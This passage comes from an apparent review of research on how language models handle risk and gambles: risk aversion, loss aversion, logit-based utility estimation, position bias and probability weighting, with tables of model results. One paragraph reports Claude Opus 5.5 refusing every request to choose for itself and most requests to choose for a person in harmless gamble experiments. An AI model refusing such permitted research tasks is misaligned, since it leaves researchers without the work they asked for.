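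OpenAI's full-size models moved from clear risk aversion to neutrality. The average certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. GPT-4.1's figure implies a σ of about 0.71, at which a credence of 0.10 appears as 0.04. The smaller OpenAI models changed less steadily, and GPT-5.4 nano was still at 7.06, but every size of GPT-5.6 was within half a token of neutrality.

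The certainty equivalent of 9.49 is below the risk-neutral value of 10 mostly because the price list moves in one-token steps. When the sure amount is 10, both options have the same expected value, so a risk-neutral agent has no reason to prefer either. If it takes the gamble over a sure 9 but takes a sure 10 over the gamble, the fitted curve crosses 50% halfway between the two, at 9.5. If it takes the gamble at 10 as well, it scores 10.5. An agent with any true certainty equivalent between 9 and 10 would also score 9.5, so that score is consistent with a σ anywhere from 0.87 to 1.

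Mikaelson and colleagues then changed details of the prompt that should not matter to an agent with a settled attitude to risk. The table shows how much the certainty equivalent varied, in tokens. The column for repeated runs gives a standard deviation, and the other columns give the largest difference between versions of the prompt.

| Model | Repeated runs | Order of options | Amounts shown together or separately | Answer format |
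|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.950 | 1.459 | 0.431 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0.022 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are measures of dispersion, so a higher value means less stability, and Opus 5 was by far the least stable of the four. Mikaelson and colleagues write that Opus 5 was "substantially more stable" than the others, but their definitions imply the opposite.

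Not every model has moved toward neutrality. In a separate test with dollar amounts and no scenario, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was more cautious than its predecessor. It valued an even chance of $400 at about $65, whereas GPT-5.6 valued it at about $190. All the gambles in the study had even odds, so the results do not show how these models treat small chances.

### Stakes, beneficiaries and realistic settings

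A model that is risk-neutral over 20 tokens may not be risk-neutral over millions of dollars. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this with gambles that paid either half or one and a half times their expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. The table shows roughly how far each model's certainty equivalent fell below the expected value.

| Model | Shortfall at $10 | Shortfall at $10 million |
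|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |

A power utility function predicts the same percentage shortfall at every stake, but each model's shortfall changed with the stake, so no single σ describes any of them. Logarithmic utility produces a shortfall of 13%, and three of the four models exceeded that at the top stake. An observer who measured GPT-5.6's risk attitude at $10 and used it to interpret a bet of millions of dollars would underestimate the model's credence.

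Two other models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 8B, stayed within 4% of expected value throughout. This is weak evidence that they are risk neutral, because the prompt stated the gamble's expected value and a model could compare the sure amount with it. Ross and colleagues' prompts also stated it. In the dollar test with no scenario, Llama valued a 50% chance of $400 at about $123, and Qwen took even the smallest sure amount on offer. The four models in the table were also given the expected value, so their caution at high stakes was not a failure to calculate it.

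The person or system that receives the payoff also matters to some models. Mikaelson and colleagues returned to the gamble for 20 tokens and told the model to choose for itself, for a person, or for another AI. The certainty equivalents were as follows:

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
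| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

The other three models in the test (Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3 8B) stayed close to 9.5 in all three conditions. A lower figure when the beneficiary is a person may not reflect the model's own attitude, since its instructions were to estimate what the beneficiary would prefer, and most people are risk averse. Whatever the reason for the lower figure, if Opus 5 bet on a person's behalf with the σ of 0.75 implied by its 7.98, a credence of 0.70 would look like 0.62.

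Models usually became more cautious when the tokens had a consequence. Some prompts told the model that its final tokens would determine how many extra processor cores an AI received, or how strongly developers would steer that AI's future answers toward helpfulness. When the beneficiary was a person, each token was worth 10 dollars. Of the 20 reliable shifts, 18 were toward the sure amount. When Opus 5 was itself the beneficiary, its certainty equivalent fell by 0.51 tokens with processor cores at stake and by 1.06 with steering. Gemini responded only to money for a person, and GPT-5.6 responded to none of the consequences. Most of the shifts were smaller than one step of the price list. Opus 5's larger shifts were comparable to the 1.46-token change in its answer when it saw the sure amounts together instead of separately, so they support only tentative conclusions.

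In 13 realistic scenarios, most models again chose close to expected value, but Opus 5 was strongly risk averse in six. Only one scenario made GPT-5.6 and Gemini cautious as well. In it, a teachers' pension fund could earn a sure annual return or take an even chance of 12% or 2%. In some runs all three models accepted a sure 5.5% or less, although the risky option averaged 7%. They explained that a shortfall would hurt retirees more than a surplus would help them. Models may be cautious about investments more generally, since the economists Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster found risk aversion in models' portfolio choices, which the next section discusses.

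A difference in values can easily be mistaken for an attitude to risk, as a scenario about AI autonomy shows. The model could make 14 out of every 100 decisions without human review, or take an even chance of making 80 or 10. The gamble averages 45, but Opus 5 took the sure 14, which is extreme risk aversion by Mikaelson and colleagues' measure. But Opus 5 wrote in its answer that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake. An agent that preferred less autonomy would take the 14 even if it were neutral toward risk. Gemini and GPT-5.6 treated autonomy as a quantity to maximize. When offered a sure 34, they calculated the gamble's average of 45 and took the gamble. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate attitudes to risk from the value of the goods at stake.

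Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, is even harder to assess because it often refused to choose. It refused every request to choose for itself, and 69% of requests to choose for a person when the tokens had no further consequence. On the autonomy scenario, it refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first, but 1% when the sure option came first. Mikaelson and colleagues left the model out of their main analysis. The answers it did give are unlikely to be representative, so they are a poor basis for estimating its risk attitude.

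### Loss aversion

Recent models show much less loss aversion than people. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, gave nine models choices over sums from £0.20 to £12. A third of these choices were whether to accept an even chance of winning one amount or losing another. Each model completed 30 independent series of 90 choices. Estimates of λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with 2.25 for Tversky and Kahneman's students and 1.96 for people in a recent meta-analysis. By the formula from the first section, a model with a λ of 0.88 accepts a bet with equal stakes when its credence in winning is above 0.47, and a model with a λ of 1.59 does so when it is above 0.61.

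Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it was worth more than the sure option, and at most 10% of the time when it was worth less. Llama 4 Maverick took it 32% of the time when it was worth more and 23% when it was worth less. None of Marks and Vollberg's choice models fitted Llama 4 Maverick's answers well, so its λ means little.

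When the two options had the same expected value, most models preferred the sure one. This preference could account for some of the smaller estimates of λ above 1. Marks and Vollberg report a λ between 1.005 and 1.04 for GPT-5 nano and call it statistically distinguishable from 1. But a model that follows expected value exactly and chooses the sure option in every tie will also produce a λ slightly above 1, even if it is not loss-averse.

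Tak and colleagues reached a similar result with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in its reasoning mode. They offered it gambles with an even chance of winning one sum or losing another and found little evidence of loss aversion. In other gambles, its utility for gains was nearly linear, and it weighted outcomes by close to their stated probabilities. But when the prompt told the model to take on a fearful state of mind, it refused practically every gamble.

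Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how each win or loss would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50. Eight of the nine models rated gains more strongly than equal losses, the opposite of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains at about +50 and large losses at about −26. If these ratings were its utilities, it would accept an even bet once its credence in winning reached about one third, but its choices followed expected value. The ratings also depended on the format. When two of the models rated all the outcomes in one prompt, their answers became nearly proportional to the amounts. Asking a model how it feels about payoffs is therefore no substitute for measuring its choices.

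### A stable attitude or an arithmetic routine

Near-neutral choices could mean that a model values each extra token or dollar equally and is indifferent to risk as such. They could also mean that the model follows a routine when it sees numbers in the prompt, multiplying each payoff by its chance, adding the results, and choosing the larger total. Mikaelson and colleagues favor the second explanation. Earlier OpenAI models chose closer to expected value when they saw all the sure amounts at once or could write out their reasoning, and both conditions make the calculation easier. A routine would also explain why newer models became more neutral and more stable at the same time, since a calculation gives the same answer however the researcher words the question.

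Newer models seem more willing to act on an expected-value calculation, rather than better at the arithmetic. Mikaelson and colleagues used other language models to classify 13,538 answers that departed from expected value, drawn from older and newer models in seven families. Most of the models stated an expected value in at least 93% of theirs and seldom got it wrong, but the older ones more often let details of the scenario outweigh the calculation. Among answers that did follow expected value, the share that ignored the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that written reasoning may not reveal what actually caused a choice.

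The best evidence that models follow a routine comes from the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, but people will pay only a small sum to play. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models for the most they would pay. At the higher of two randomness settings, 26 models named a finite amount (median $10), and at the lower setting, 25 did (median $20).

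These answers look like human caution. Huang and colleagues then limited the game to 20 tosses, with a prize of 2²⁰ dollars (about $1 million) if heads never came up. This made the expected value exactly $21, because each of the 20 tosses contributes one dollar and the final prize contributes one more. Depending on the setting, 25 or 26 of the 28 models then fell into the study's category for bids of exactly $21.

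No stable attitude to risk can explain this for the models that had bid less than $21 for the original game. The limited game pays the same as the original if heads comes up within 20 tosses, and less otherwise. Anyone who prefers more money to less should therefore pay at least as much for the original, however cautious they are. At least half of the finite bids for the original game were $10 or lower at the higher setting, so many models must have offered more for the worse game. They seem to have bid the expected value when it was finite, and otherwise a modest sum like those people give. Even when Huang and colleagues made the models calculate the infinite expected value first, 23 of the 28 named a finite amount.

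This evidence is limited because Huang and colleagues switched off the reasoning mode in most models and allowed only a number as the answer. A model might treat such a question as a request for the fair price. The routine also cannot explain all the results, since GPT-5.6 was cautious over $10 million and over pensions. But it explains more of them than a settled indifference to risk does, at least for the models whose answers barely change between scenarios.

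### What this means for bets without stated chances

The two explanations predict the same choices when the prompt states the chances, but different choices for a bet on an event such as whether another model will answer a mathematics question correctly, as in Todasco's experiment. If a model has a stable, neutral attitude to risk, its price for a ticket directly reveals its credence, whether or not the prompt states a probability.

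When evaluating a gamble, a reasoning model may write down an estimated probability, such as 70%, and multiply it by the prize. An observer would then infer 70% from the model's bet, but this is close to the probability the model would have reported if asked. Agreement between the bet and the report would therefore be weak evidence that the model uses that estimate when it does not calculate.

If the model does not settle on a probability, it may fall back on a rule that does not show in its choices between known chances. Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B strongly preferred a bet with a known 50% chance of winning to an equivalent bet on an unknown mix, even though it was close to risk-neutral in ordinary gambles. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion. An observer who had measured the model's σ as 1 would conclude that it assigned the unknown bet a lower probability of winning,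 when the choice may only reflect ambiguity aversion.

Offering bets on both sides of the same question can expose this problem. Suppose a model is risk neutral when it knows the chances, but pays 40 coins for a ticket that returns 100 if an event happens and 40 coins for a ticket that returns 100 if it doesn't. Read directly as probabilities, these prices are 0.4 and 0.4, which add up to 0.8, so they cannot both be the model's credences. Researchers could also measure risk attitude with gambles whose chances they know but do not state in the prompt, as Ge and colleagues did with payoff histories. Risk neutrality in these gambles would be a better reason to read a credence directly from a bet than risk neutrality when the prompt states a 50% chance.

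## Separating preference from choice noise and position bias

If a model takes a sure 40 points over a coin flip for 100 in 60% of runs, that figure depends on how the model values the two options, how randomly the software picks the model's words, and which option the prompt lists first. Ge et al. and Mikaelson et al. both found models whose choices changed when the options switched places. An observer who ignores randomness and order will mistake some of their effects for an attitude to risk, and will then misjudge the model's credence as well.

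### How a model's answer is sampled

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a symbol. Before each token it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax rule turns these scores into probabilities, and the software draws the next token at random:

P(i) = e^(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(uⱼ/τ),

where uᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, a setting that the user can often choose. If the prompt asks for A or B and no other token has a noticeable chance, only the gap between the two logits matters, and P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/τ)).

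If the logit for A is 0.4 higher than the logit for B, the model answers A 60% of the time at temperature 1, 69% at temperature 0.5, and 55% at temperature 2. A choice frequency therefore means little unless the researcher knows the temperature.

At temperature zero the software always picks the token with the highest logit. If the logit for A is higher than the logit for B, the answer is A every time, whether the gap is 0.4 or 4, so the answers give a ranking of the options but not the strength of the preference. Running the same prompt 100 times therefore gives little more information than running it once.

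### Logits as utilities

Economists explain why a person picks A on Monday and B on Tuesday with a random utility model. Each option has a fixed utility plus a random shock, and the person takes the option with the higher total. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that softmax sampling is exactly such a model:

Uᵢ = uᵢ + τ·ηᵢ,

where the logit uᵢ is the fixed part and each ηᵢ is an independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of a draw below x is exp(−e^(−x)). To prove it, they hold the shock to token i fixed, multiply together the chances that every other token falls short of it, and then average over all possible values of that shock. The result is 1 / Σⱼ e^((uⱼ−uᵢ)/τ), which is the softmax rule. Temperature is the scale of the noise.

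With human subjects, economists can only infer the fixed part from choices. With an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, a researcher can read the logits from a single run.

But the equivalence holds for any numbers that go through softmax. The logits for the next word of a recipe also fit a random utility model, so the proof isn't evidence that a model has preferences. To treat a logit gap as a difference in utility, Buchanan and Foster assume that each logit equals κ·V plus a constant. V is the value of the option that the label stands for, κ is a scale that is the same across prompts, and the constant is the same for every token within a prompt. The assumption fails if the gap depends on where an option appears in the list or on which other options accompany it, and both are testable.

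It is harder to test whether the logit gap measures strength of preference at all, because the gap can also reflect the model's confidence in its answer. Suppose two portfolios carry the same risk and one returns a tenth of a percentage point more. A model may be almost certain that the higher-return portfolio is the right answer, and so have a large logit gap, even though the difference in value is tiny.

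### Twelve models choose portfolios

Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between two annual portfolios, each described by an expected return (2% to 18%) and a standard deviation (10% to 55%). Seven models were open-weight, including Gemma 4 31B and two sizes of Qwen 3, and five were proprietary, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every model had to answer with a single token, without reasoning first. For the open-weight models, they read the logits. For the proprietary models, they sampled each of 400 pairs 20 times in each order and estimated the same quantities from the choices.

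They describe the value of a portfolio with expected return m and standard deviation s, both in percent, as

V = m − β·(m² + s²).

A risk-neutral agent has β = 0 and takes the higher expected return whatever the standard deviation. All twelve estimates of β were above zero, from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. For a portfolio with a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, these estimates imply that Qwen would accept a return as low as 8.4% to bring the standard deviation down to 20%, while Ministral would accept 3.3%.

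Choice noise probably did not cause this result. Random variation makes a model respond less sharply to both return and risk, which lowers κ, but β depends on the ratio of the two responses. Arithmetic errors cannot explain the result either, because the prompt stated each expected return. The models may have followed ordinary investment advice, which treats a high standard deviation as a drawback, so the finding does not conflict with the near-neutral choices of newer models in plain gambles.

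The size of β is less reliable than its sign. When Buchanan and Foster presented the same portfolios in a compact format, Ministral's β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, which is practically risk neutral. Gemma 4's β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 under all three wordings they tried.

### Which consistency tests the models failed

Buchanan and Foster also checked whether the choices fit any stable utility function. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on six tests:

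| Test | What a perfect score requires | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All probability goes to the listed labels | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios are equally likely choices | 0.00 to 0.84 |
| Monotonicity | The portfolio with more return and less risk is the likelier choice | 1.00 for all |
| Transitivity | A over B and B over C implies A over C | 0.86 to 1.00 |
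| Continuity | Gradually improving a portfolio takes it through a point of indifference | 1.00 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.12 to 0.92 |

The models ranked portfolios sensibly, but their choices also depended on how the options were presented. When both options were the same portfolio, Llama 3.1 8B had the best score, 0.84, which corresponds to a split of about 58 to 42. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.00, meaning it nearly always chose the same label. On the last test, which added a third option, Gemma 4 scored 0.12. That corresponds to a shift of about 2.7 in the logit gap, enough to turn an even choice into 94 to 6. Researchers should therefore not add a third option, such as declining both bets, to only some of the prompts in a study.

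The scores are a poor way to rank models on these two failures, because a model with larger logit gaps loses more points for the same relative change. Buchanan and Foster trained copies of one model to the same risk attitude at different logit scales, and found that quadrupling the scale lowered the independence score from 0.95 to 0.50.

Buchanan and Foster's own breakdown shows that position often decides choices between different portfolios, which contradicts the statement in their main results that it matters only when the portfolios are identical and so has no economic consequence. They counted how often an open-weight model favored the same place in the list after the two portfolios had swapped places. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons where the higher return came with higher risk, and in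 42% of those where the fitted utilities were equal. These closer choices are the ones that reveal a risk attitude.

### Correcting for position bias

The usual remedy is to present every pair in both orders, but the researcher also has to combine the two results correctly. Suppose that a model's true logit gap in favor of an option is 0.4, and that whichever option comes first gains 1.0. At temperature 1:

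| | Logit gap | How often the model chooses the option |
|---|---|---|
| Option listed first | 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 | 80% |
| Option listed second | 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6 | 35% |
| Average of the two gaps | 0.4 | 60% |
| Average of the two frequencies | – | 58% |

The bias has opposite signs in the two orders, so averaging the gaps removes it. Averaging the frequencies leaves some of it, because the softmax curve flattens toward 0% and 100%. The error is small here but grows with the bias. If the true gap is 2 and the bias is 3, the frequencies are 99% and 27%, which average to 63% instead of the correct 88%.

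Averaged frequencies still show which option the model prefers, since they are above 50% exactly when the true gap is positive. They are therefore good enough for locating a certainty equivalent at the 50% point. But they make preferences look weaker than they are, which matters for any method that estimates utility or noise from the strength of a choice.

A researcher who sees only a model's answers can convert each frequency p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and average the results. The 80% and 35% above give 1.39 and −0.62, which average 0.38. If the model chooses the same option in every run, the log-odds are infinite, and it is better to fit all the pairs together with a separate term for position.

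Position bias makes the problem with temperature zero worse. The model in the table would always take whichever option came first, so the researcher could not detect its preference of 0.4.

Averaging the gaps assumes that the bias is equally strong in both orders of a pair, but allows it to differ between pairs. This helps because the bias of Qwen 3 8B averaged 0.30 toward the first option in one set of portfolio pairs and about 0.99 toward the second in randomly drawn sets. Measuring the bias once, for example with two identical options, and subtracting that value everywhere would have made some of Qwen's results worse.

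### How noise imitates a risk attitude

Errors that favor neither option can still bias a measured risk attitude if the agent's true switch point is not in the middle of the price list. For example, an error-free agent might make two safe choices on a ten-row list and then switch to the risky option. A second agent with the same preferences picks the wrong option 10% of the time. It has eight chances to err toward safety and only two to err toward risk, so it makes 2.6 safe choices on average and looks more risk averse. On a ten-row list where the error-free agent makes eight safe choices, the second agent averages 7.4 and looks less risk averse.

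An agent that answers at random makes five safe choices on average on any list of ten. On Holt and Laury's list, that is one more than a risk-neutral person makes, so random answers would look like moderate risk aversion.

*Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated the problem with a large sample of Danes. Earlier experiments had suggested that people with lower cognitive ability were more risk averse. Andersson and colleagues could make the correlation negative or positive in the same population by changing the price list, so cognitive ability seemed to be related to how randomly people chose rather than to their attitude to risk. Comparisons between small and large language models, or older and newer ones, can mislead in the same way, because the weaker model often chooses more randomly.

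Running each row repeatedly offers some protection against random errors. If a model answers at random in 20% of runs and otherwise follows its preferences, the sure amount it chooses half the time does not change. Counting safe choices does not offer this protection. *Robust Inference in Risk Elicitation Tasks* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2018) recommends balancing the lists, so that errors raise the estimate on some and lower it on others, and using a statistical model that lets the amount of noise differ between subjects.

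The statistical model can create a problem of its own. The most common approach adds random shocks to the expected utilities, as in the formula from Buchanan and Foster, but with a power utility function in place of the logits. One would expect a more risk-averse agent to choose the riskier gamble less often. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, show that this need not hold. Their example is a choice between a sure $5 and a gamble with a 10% chance of $60 and otherwise $1. With utility x^σ/σ and a noise scale of 1, the predicted choices are:

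| σ (lower means more risk averse) | Chance of taking the gamble |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.25 | 22% |
| 0 (logarithmic utility) | 23% |
| −1 | 33% |
| −4 | 44% |

Below a σ of 0.25, more risk aversion makes a model more likely to take the gamble, because the utilities of all the payoffs move closer together as σ falls, until the noise outweighs the difference between the options. A model that took the gamble in 33% of runs could have a σ of −1 or of about 0.68, and this choice alone is not enough to tell which.

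Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the reversal occurs at some level of risk aversion for every pair of gambles in which one is riskier and neither is better for everyone. The reversal also affected estimates from 253 people's data, where the standard approach gave a σ of 0.34 and an approach without the reversal gave 0.25. For the most risk-averse subjects, the figures were −0.46 and −0.87 respectively.

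They solve this by putting the noise on the risk parameter, so that σ varies from run to run and the agent takes the gamble whenever that run's σ is high enough. The chance of taking the gamble then always falls as risk aversion rises. When one option is a sure amount, a simpler fix is to put the noise on the certainty equivalent. The standard fit gave the erratic but risk-neutral model described earlier a σ of 0. With noise on the certainty equivalent, the model's choices imply that it values an even chance of 1,000 points at 500, which gives the correct σ of 1. Buchanan and Foster avoid the problem by choosing a utility function in which the gap between two portfolios changes in proportion to β.

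### Lapses and repeated choices

Some errors have nothing to do with how close the options are. A model may misread the prompt or garble its answer, and it will then sometimes choose an option that is worse in every respect. Noise on σ alone cannot produce such a choice. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, add a lapse rate, ε, for these cases. For a single choice among n options, their rule is

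P(i) = (1 − ε) · e^(κVᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(κVⱼ) + ε/n,

where the precision κ sets how closely choices follow the values V.

Leaving out ε distorts the estimates of the other parameters. Suppose κ is 1 and ε is 0.1. The model picks the better of two options 95% of the time when its advantage is 8 units of utility, and 71% of the time when its advantage is 1 unit. A rule without lapses can match the 95% only by lowering κ to 0.37, and it then predicts 59% for the closer choice. The fit may instead add curvature to the utility function, because extra curvature shrinks large advantages more than small ones. The lapses are then mistaken for risk aversion.

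When a model makes several choices in the same conversation, it may also tend to repeat its last choice. Abels and colleagues account for this by adding a constant to the score of the model's last action. A negative constant would mean the model tends to switch. On a price list that starts with small sure amounts, a model that repeats its choices will stay with the gamble too long and look more risk seeking than it is. If the list starts with large sure amounts, the same habit looks like risk aversion.

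Abels and colleagues fitted their full model, which also allows for limited planning, to three open-weight language models playing games about shared resources. They ran 100 of the 500 scenarios in each game ten times each, because only repeated runs show how much a language model's choices vary when the scenario stays the same. Estimating preferences and errors together predicted choices in new scenarios better than estimating preferences on the assumption that choices were nearly error-free.

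The fitted noise combines randomness from sampling, at a temperature of 0.6 throughout, with mistakes in judging the options and anything else the assumed utility function leaves out. The data also cannot determine the scale of utility and the precision κ separately, because multiplying every utility by ten and dividing κ by ten leaves each probability the same. Abels and colleagues fix the scale by convention, making the weights in the utility function add up to 1. They acknowledge that joint fitting does not uniquely separate preference from error.

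Allowing for errors also did not make the estimates hold across tasks. In one-shot tests with no persona, all three models seemed to value a partner's payoff about as much as their own, but in the games they gave it almost no weight. The mismatch remained in the final round, when there were no later rounds to plan for.

### Models that reason before they answer

When a model reasons before answering, the logits for its final answer token do not give its choice probabilities. Once it has written that option B is better, those logits mostly reflect that sentence, and the gap between them will be large however close the decision was. The reasoning may reach a different conclusion in another run, so the researcher has to sample complete answers and count the choices. Each token is still drawn from a softmax distribution, but the choice frequency averages over many chains of reasoning, so fitting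 a logistic curve to it requires an assumption, as it does for people.

Reasoning does not necessarily remove position bias either. Buchanan and Foster had four small models explain themselves before choosing, and the bias grew in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 0.17 to 2.63. Part of that increase occurred because the model's logits became more sensitive to returns, but the bias also grew relative to that sensitivity, from the equivalent of 4.5 percentage points of expected return to 14. Option order hardly affected the reasoning models in Ge and colleagues' study, but those models are much stronger than these four, so each new model should be tested separately.

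### A working protocol

A researcher who can only sample a model's answers can keep most of these errors out of a risk estimate as follows.

1. Present each pair in both orders, and swap the labels separately from the order. If the first option is always A, a liking for the letter A looks the same as a liking for first place. Arbitrary letters are safer than "1" and "2", which suggest a ranking, although Buchanan and Foster found that random labels made no meaningful difference in their task.
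2. Ask about one row at a time, each in a fresh context. This prevents repetition, and also the drift toward the middle of a visible list that Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues (2015), in *Controlling for Compromise Effects Debiases Estimates of Preference Parameters*, found in 550 people.
3. Sample at temperature 1 where the provider allows it, and switch off any setting that discards unlikely tokens. Such settings can turn a 5% choice into one that never appears.
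4. Run each version often enough for the purpose. With 100 runs in each order, the corrected gap of 0.4 in the example above has a standard error of about 0.16, which is enough to distinguish it from zero but not from 0.2. With 20 runs in each order the standard error is 0.37, so a study that small has to pool many pairs.
5. Include some choices in which one option is plainly worse, like the last row of Holt and Laury's list. With two options and random lapses, the lapse rate is about twice the share of runs in which the model picks the worse one.
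6. Fit position, precision and lapses together with the risk attitude, and test the result on choices left out of the fit. Count refusals and invalid answers separately, because treating them as safe choices would add risk aversion that the model has not shown.

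## Telling probability weighting from distorted belief

Repeating a prompt and swapping the options removes much of the noise and position bias from a model's choices, but the model may still choose as if a stated 10% chance of winning were 19%. This could be probability weighting, which is an attitude to risk, or the model may not believe the stated 10%. An observer who wants to measure the model's beliefs has to correct for probability weighting but not for a distorted belief.

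### The weighting function

Prospect theory multiplies the value of a payoff by a decision weight, w(p), rather than by its probability, p. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula for the weight is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

Researchers estimate γ, σ and λ together from a set of choices. When γ = 1, each probability is weighted at its actual value. When γ is below 1, small probabilities get more weight than their actual values, and large ones get less. Among the students Tversky and Kahneman tested, the median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

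| Stated chance | Weight at γ = 0.61 | Weight at γ = 0.80 | Weight at γ = 1.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 99% | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

At γ = 0.61, the weights of a 10% chance and a 90% chance add up to 0.90. Coherent probabilities of an event and its complement must add up to 1, so these weights cannot be coherent probabilities, although they could still be incoherent ones.

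Probability weighting can push a betting price in the opposite direction from utility curvature. With σ = 0.88 and no weighting, an agent pays 7 coins for a 10% chance of 100. Adding weighting with γ = 0.61 raises the price to 15. The same agent, with weighting, pays 68 for a 90% chance of 100. An observer who assumes risk neutrality will therefore think the agent overestimates the 10% chance and underestimates the 90% chance.

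### What a non-linear fit could mean

Suppose the prompt states a 10% chance and the fitted weight is 0.19. The model may accept the 10% but give it extra influence, which is probability weighting in the proper sense. It may doubt the stated chance, perhaps because it suspects a trick. It may accept the chance but miscalculate what the gamble is worth. Or it may echo human choices from its training text. These explanations predict different behavior in new tasks:

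| Explanation | Chance the model uses when no prize is at stake | New payoffs or wording | Expected value supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra influence | 10% | Weight stays the same | Weight stays the same |
| Doubt | More than 10% | Weight stays the same if the doubt does | Little change |
| Miscalculation | 10% | Weight varies with the difficulty of the sum | Distortion mostly disappears |
| Echo | 10% | Distortion weakens in unfamiliar gambles | May persist |

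Echoing is the hardest to test, because a model may still be imitating when the gambles are unfamiliar. If the imitation carried over to every new gamble, an observer could treat it as an attitude to risk, since an agent's credences are only what it acts as if it believes.

In Ross and colleagues' study, GPT-4 Turbo distorted chances only for losses. Miscalculation is an unlikely cause because the prompts stated the expected value. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) reports a milder version of the same split in Qwen2.5 32B, with a γ of 1.001 for gains and 0.80 for losses. General doubt about stated chances doesn't explain this split, because it should affect gains too. Pessimism about losses doesn't fit either, because a γ of 0.80 raises a 10% chance of a loss to 14% but lowers a 90% chance to 84%.

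### Why fitted values of γ are not beliefs

In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave seven models Tanaka and colleagues' 35 pairs of gambles, 256 times each. Their estimates of γ ranged from 0.58 to 3.65. The table compares some of these estimates with those from other studies that used the same weighting formula. Where it lists two values for Ge and colleagues, they fitted the same choices in two ways.

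| Model | Study | γ | What a stated 10% counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Wang and colleagues | 3.65 | Less than 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ge and colleagues | 0.75 or 3.59 | 16% or less than 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Wang and colleagues | 0.87 | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Corazzini and colleagues | 1.00 (gains), 0.80 (losses) | 10%, 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Wang and colleagues | 0.81 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ge and colleagues | 0.89 or 0.94 | 12% or 11% |
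| GPT-5 Mini | Wang and colleagues | 2.89 | About 0.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | Ge and colleagues | 0.81 or 1.16 | 14% or 7% |
| People | Ge and colleagues | 0.79 or 0.13 | 15% or 1% |

Ge and colleagues' two versions differ only in how they treat losses. The standard version has a loss-aversion multiplier and one parameter for choice noise, while their preferred version drops the multiplier and lets the noise differ between gains and losses. The choice of version moves Qwen2.5 7B's figure for a 10% chance from 16% to almost nothing, which could not happen if γ measured how likely the model thought that chance was. The published 95% interval for GPT-5.1 in the preferred version, 1.14 to 1.22, excludes the estimate of 0.81, which suggests that two quite different curves fit its choices about equally well. The value for people is 0.13, at which the formula gives a 50% chance less weight than a 1% chance,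 although nobody believes that a 50% chance is the less likely of the two.

There are also reasons to doubt Wang and colleagues' extreme values. They fixed the amount of choice noise in advance, so γ may partly reflect that noise. Their fit for Qwen2.5 7B has a small prediction error but barely beats random guessing, which can happen only if many of the model's choices were close to 50–50. They also told GPT-5 Mini and Gemini not to calculate expected values, so the estimates for those models may not describe their usual behavior.

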